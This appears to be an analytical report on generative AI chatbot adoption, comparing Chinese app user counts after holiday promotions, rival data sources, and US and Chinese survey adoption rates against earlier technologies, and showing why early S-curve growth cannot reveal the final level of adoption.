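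The campaigns produced very high daily user counts. QuestMobile estimated that more than 73.5 million people used Qwen on 7 February and that Doubao passed 144 million daily users after the gala aired on 16 February (Ruwitch, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) gave Doubao 78.7 million daily users on 7 February, a figure that probably also comes from QuestMobile. Qwen had therefore almost caught up with the market leader that day.

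By 30 September, Qwen had fallen to 29 million daily users by QuestMobile's count, 61% fewer than on 7 February. Doubao had 181 million, about a quarter more than its gala peak and six times as many as Qwen.

Alibaba's vouchers may also have made Qwen's retention look better than it was. AICPB.com, a Chinese site that tracks AI apps, found that Qwen had the smallest drop of the three chatbots immediately after the holiday and credited its "practical, everyday use cases". But Alibaba had extended the vouchers until 3 March, so people still had a financial reason to open the app when AICPB.com published this on 25 February. Morgan Stanley said at the time that Qwen's real retention remained to be seen.

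The promotion left Qwen with a much larger monthly audience, though many of those people use it only occasionally. On 30 September, its daily users equaled 18% of its monthly users, compared with 43% for Doubao.

Paid advertising continued after the holiday. According to QuestMobile, Qwen accounted for 35.9% of conventional advertising by the ten biggest AI advertisers in the first half of 2026, and Yuanbao for 32.8%. DeepSeek took little part in the campaigns. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI app market*, found that DeepSeek's monthly user count barely changed between January and March, so the other companies' giveaways don't seem to have led many of its users to leave altogether.

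A burst of promotion like this can make a growth rate almost meaningless. Suppose someone calculates Doubao's doubling time from daily users in February and on 30 September:

- Starting from 78.7 million on 7 February, the doubling time is about 6 months.
- Starting from 144 million after the gala on 16 February, it is about 22 months.

The starting points are nine days apart, and neither is a normal day because the holiday campaigns had already begun by 7 February. Comparing September 2025 with September 2026 avoids this problem, because neither month contains the holiday. Doubao's monthly users rose from 172 million to 419 million over that year, a doubling time of just over 9 months. This is a fair average for the year, but growth slowed at the end.

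### Company claims and rival rankings

The daily counts also allow some comparison of figures from QuestMobile, AICPB.com and the companies. The AICPB.com figures come from Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026). All figures are in millions of daily users.

| Chatbot and date | Company or insiders | QuestMobile | AICPB.com |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
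| Doubao, late 2025 | More than 100 | | |
| Doubao, early February 2026 | | | About 25 |
| Doubao, holiday peak | | More than 144 | More than 100 |
| Qwen, 7 February 2026 | | More than 73.5 | |
| Qwen, 16 February 2026 | | | 30 |
| Yuanbao, holiday peak | More than 50 | | 50 |
| Doubao, September 2026 | More than 200 | 181 | |

QuestMobile and AICPB.com disagree most about Qwen. AICPB.com's peak of 30 million is less than half of QuestMobile's figure for nine days earlier, and AICPB.com ranks Qwen last of the three chatbots in its survey. Alibaba hadn't disclosed its own daily figures by the end of March, so neither estimate could be checked against a company count.

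AICPB.com's figures for Doubao before the gala look much too low. The site found that Doubao's peak was about four times its level in early February, which implies about 25 million daily users at that time. People inside ByteDance had told the Chinese news site 36Kr that Doubao passed 100 million daily users in late 2025, and Caixin Global's figure for 7 February was 78.7 million, about three times AICPB.com's estimate. However, AICPB.com's peak for Yuanbao almost exactly matches Tencent's announcement, so the site's method doesn't seem to undercount every app by the same amount.

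QuestMobile's numbers are closer to those from ByteDance insiders. In September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Doubao had passed 200 million daily users. QuestMobile's figure for September 30 was about 10% lower. ByteDance may count people who use Doubao on computers, as it did in 2024, or the 200 million may refer to an unusually busy day. The gap is small compared with the disagreement over Qwen, which is some reason to prefer QuestMobile's series for Doubao.

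### Use per person

Doubao's users are growing in number but each is using it a little less. The average user opened it 72.0 times in September 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026), which was 6.1% less than in June. Time per user fell 7.8%, to 132.5 minutes a month. DeepSeek's average user opened it 65.9 times, up 5.8%, and spent 136.7 minutes on it, up 9.5%. (杨's summary of the third-quarter report has 64.9 for DeepSeek, which would make the increase about 4%.)

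The other chatbots had much lower averages: 38.7 uses for Yuanbao, 26.2 for Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, and fewer than 20 each for Qwen and Ernie. Qwen had more monthly users than DeepSeek in September, but DeepSeek's users opened it more than twice as many times in total.

Doubao's fall was part of a wider decline across all standalone apps, where monthly uses per person fell from 92.7 in June to 88.2 in September. QuestMobile attributes the decline to fading interest in AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. It also says the decline reflects a healthier mix of users rather than a loss of users, but offers little evidence for this.

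Changes in who uses each app could produce the same pattern. New users tend to be lighter users, so a growing app's average can fall even if nobody changes their habits, and an app's average can rise if its least active users leave. Multiplying users by uses per person gives a better estimate of total use. By this measure, Doubao's use grew about 3% between June and September, while its number of users grew 9.7%. DeepSeek's use was almost unchanged, even though its number of users fell by 7 million.

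## How the growth compares with that of earlier technologies

People usually compare the growth of chatbots with that of earlier technologies by counting the months from a product's launch until it reaches a round number of users, or by measuring the share of a population that uses each technology a few years after it arrived.

### Months to 100 million

ChatGPT's reputation as the fastest-growing app in history dates from 1 February 2023. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that day that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). They relied on Similarweb data showing 123 million unique visitors, up 116% from December. According to Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*, they also noted that TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100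 million monthly users and Instagram two and a half years.

Many of those visitors were probably just trying ChatGPT out. About 13 million came on an average day, so the month's 123 million visitors each came on about 3.3 days on average (13 × 31 / 123).

OpenAI's later figure of 100 million weekly users, from November 2023, is compatible with the UBS estimate. At 13 million visitors a day, an average week in January had at most 91 million different visitors, so the weekly count probably passed 100 million later than the monthly count did. But at Kepios's ratio of 1.3 monthly users per weekly user, the November figure implies only 130 million monthly users, not much more than in January. Either ChatGPT grew little for most of 2023, or people used it less regularly then and the ratio was higher.

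The record lasted five months, until Meta's social network Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within five days of its launch in July 2023. Sign-ups aren't the same as active users, though, and people could join with an existing Instagram account.

### Months to a billion

In October 2026 The News in Data used company figures to compare how long six products took to reach a billion users.

| Product | Launch date used | Months to a billion | Count |
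| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | Monthly |
| Gemini | March 2023, as Bard | 41 | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | September 2017 | 49 | Monthly |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | February 2004 | 103 | Monthly |

Each product reached a billion users faster than every product launched before it, which suggests that the speed depends heavily on when a product launched. Fewer than a billion people were online when Facebook launched in 2004, so it couldn't have reached a billion users quickly however popular it was. More than five billion were online when ChatGPT launched. Facebook's billion users in 2012 were roughly 40% of the world's internet users, while ChatGPT's billion in 2026 were about a sixth. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds a similar trend over the past century, with newer technologies generally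 spreading through American households faster than older ones.

Meta AI and Gemini were also available through apps and phones that billions of people already used, so how quickly they gained users partly reflects how fast a company can roll out a feature.

ChatGPT's time looks long because it is the only product in the table measured by weekly users. If its monthly users were 1.3 times its weekly users, it would have passed a billion monthly users around September 2025, when its weekly count reached 769 million. That would be about 34 months after launch, faster than Gemini but much slower than Meta AI.

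The choice of count can even reverse a ranking. UBS used monthly visitors and had ChatGPT reaching 100 million well before TikTok. The News in Data used OpenAI's weekly figures and found that TikTok was ahead of ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years. (TikTok's line also includes users it absorbed from another app, Musical.ly, in 2018.)

Differing launch dates are a smaller problem for these comparisons. The News in Data reported that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, counting from its launch at Harvard. CTV News reported six years, probably counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

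Comparing how many months products took to reach a given number of users is most useful when they launched at about the same time and their companies publish the same kind of user count. It is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT appeals to people more than Facebook did.

### Adoption rates in the United States

Adoption rates, which come from surveys, avoid some of these problems. The best-known comparison comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They first surveyed Americans about generative AI in August 2024 and have repeated the survey every quarter, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). The first results were based on just over 5,000 people, according to Fortune (2024).

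The online survey covers adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents with jobs answer whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and count as users if they say yes to either question. Respondents without jobs answer only one question, "Do you use Generative AI?"

Nearly 40% of survey respondents used generative AI in August 2024, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure (Harvard Gazette, 2024). They counted from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

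Those starting dates are reasonable, but others would give different results. If the count began in 1977, when Apple started selling the Apple II, personal computers would have taken seven years to reach 20% adoption instead of three. Some people used generative AI before ChatGPT, and counting from an earlier date would shrink its lead over the internet.

The latest adoption rate for generative AI is 61.8%, for the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The same series gives 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024, about five points more than the researchers first reported for that August. Their 2024 working paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, put the rate at nearly 40% for late 2024 and found that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer. The version published in *Management Science*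 in 2026 put the late 2024 rate at 45% and found that AI had spread at work faster than the computer. Comparing the original 40% with the latest 61.8% therefore overstates the growth by about five points, or roughly two quarters of growth.

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put American use at 31.3% of the working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, much lower than the survey rate of 57.9% for that quarter. Microsoft relies on usage data, which may miss people whom a survey would count, while survey respondents may overstate their use. Even 31.3% is well above the personal computer's 20% after three years, but it would make generative AI's lead much smaller.

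### Adoption rates in China

CNNIC has surveyed internet use in China since 1997 and now does the same for generative AI, so both series come from one organisation.

| Technology | Date | Users (millions) | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet | June 2007 | 162 | 12.3% |
| Internet | December 2008 | 298 | 22.6% |
| Internet | December 2025 | 1,125 | 80.1% |
| Generative AI | December 2024 | 249 | 17.7% |
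| Generative AI | June 2025 | 515 | 36.5% |
| Generative AI | December 2025 | 602 | 42.8% |
| Generative AI | June 2026 | More than 700 | More than 50% |

The early internet figures come from Pew Research Center (2007) and CNNIC's *The Internet Timeline of China (2008)*. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) gives the June 2025 figure, and CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) gives the December 2024 and December 2025 figures.

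The newest figure, reported in September by *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (Xinhua, 2026), may be less reliable than the others. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) describes it as an estimate. The same announcement also said that 76.0% of users ask AI to answer questions, exactly the same share as in the December survey, so CNNIC may have reused some older results.

Internet use rose by about 10 percentage points in the 18 months to December 2008. Generative AI use rose by more than 32 points in the 18 months to June 2026, but 19 of those points came in the first half of 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

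This comparison also favours the newer technology. Getting online in 2007 required a connection and a computer or suitable phone, while most people who started using AI in 2025 already had everything they needed. CNNIC's methods have changed too. *中国互联网络发展状况统计报告（2000/1）* (2000) based its information about users on 202,432 valid answers to questionnaires that websites linked to. CNNIC now telephones a random sample of residents aged six and over.

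#### Comparing the two countries

At the end of 2025, the adoption rate was 55.9% among adults aged 18 to 64 in the United States and 42.8% in China. The two rates are not directly comparable because CNNIC divides by China's whole population, including small children and the elderly.

CNNIC's age breakdown allows a rough correction. People aged 20 to 59 made up 68.5% of China's generative AI users, or about 412 million. The country has roughly 800 million people of those ages, so about 52% of them used generative AI, which closes most of the gap.

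The questions also differ. CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months, while the American survey counts anyone who says they use one, with no time limit. Someone who tried a chatbot once in those six months would count in China but might well answer no in the United States. The two countries' adoption rates are probably similar, but the surveys can't show which is higher.

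### Depth of use and cost

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing generative AI with the personal computer by adoption rate. A chatbot is free to try, while an IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, and adoption rates do not measure how many hours people spend using either. They argue that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the computer after accounting for cost and hours of use.

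In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan compared the 40% adoption rate with an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. That is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use it.

American survey data suggest that most users have done more than try a chatbot once. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of respondents used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users did so every week, but only a quarter did so every day. As a share of all respondents, about 55% used it weekly, far above the 20% figure for the personal computer, and about 15% used it daily, which is below that figure. But the personal computer figure wasn't limited to daily users either, so a fair comparison would need data on how much people used computers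 in the early 1980s.

Use at work is also patchy. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow", meaning that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI, not that each person spends little time on it.

The Chinese data support the objection more strongly. In December 2025 the average user of a standalone AI app spent 143 minutes a month on it, according to QuestMobile data cited by CNNIC. That was less than 2% of the average Chinese internet user's time online, which was 32.5 hours a week. For phone makers' assistants, the average was 5.7 minutes a month. Average use of standalone apps had risen to 183 minutes a month by mid-2026, though, according to TechNode (2026).

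OpenAI also found that, six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than when they started and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It took a 0.1% sample of users who created accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until the end of May, so only those who joined by about the end of November could have had six months of use.

The sample leaves out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account. OpenAI measured growth relative to those 28 days, so it couldn't calculate a percentage for them. But they are the clearest examples of the shallow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. OpenAI also doesn't say how it treats people who stopped using ChatGPT later. Suppose 100 people each send two messages a day at first, and six months later half have left while the rest send three. Messages per remaining user have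 risen 50%, but total messages have fallen from 200 a day to 150.

Fewer than a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. A low price helps a technology spread quickly, and that doesn't make the adoption rates wrong. But opening a free app is weaker evidence that someone values it than buying an expensive computer was.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the final level

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. The usual formula is

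N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where N(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the time when the count reaches half of K. Long before t0, the curve is almost the same as plain exponential growth, N(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t0)). A higher ceiling with a later midpoint then gives nearly the same numbers as a lower ceiling with an earlier one.

Curves A and B show two possible futures for an invented chatbot, in millions of users. Curve A has a ceiling of 1 billion users (r = 0.100 a month, t0 = 40 months), and curve B has a ceiling of 4 billion (r = 0.097 a month, t0 = 55.6 months).

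| Month | Curve A | Curve B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | 57 | 57 |
| 18 | 100 | 102 |
| 24 | 168 | 178 |
| 36 | 401 | 520 |
| 60 | 881 | 2,420 |

For the first 18 months the curves differ by at most 2%, which is less than the rounding in most company announcements. By month 60, one is almost three times as high as the other.

Later data narrow the range of possible ceilings only slowly. The American adoption rate has already passed 60%, but curves with ceilings of 80% and 100% can both rise from the survey's 44.6% to its 61.8% while staying within about two percentage points of every quarter in between. In the third quarter of 2027 they would still be only three points apart, at about 70% and 73%. By the third quarter of 2031 they would be at 79% and 93%.
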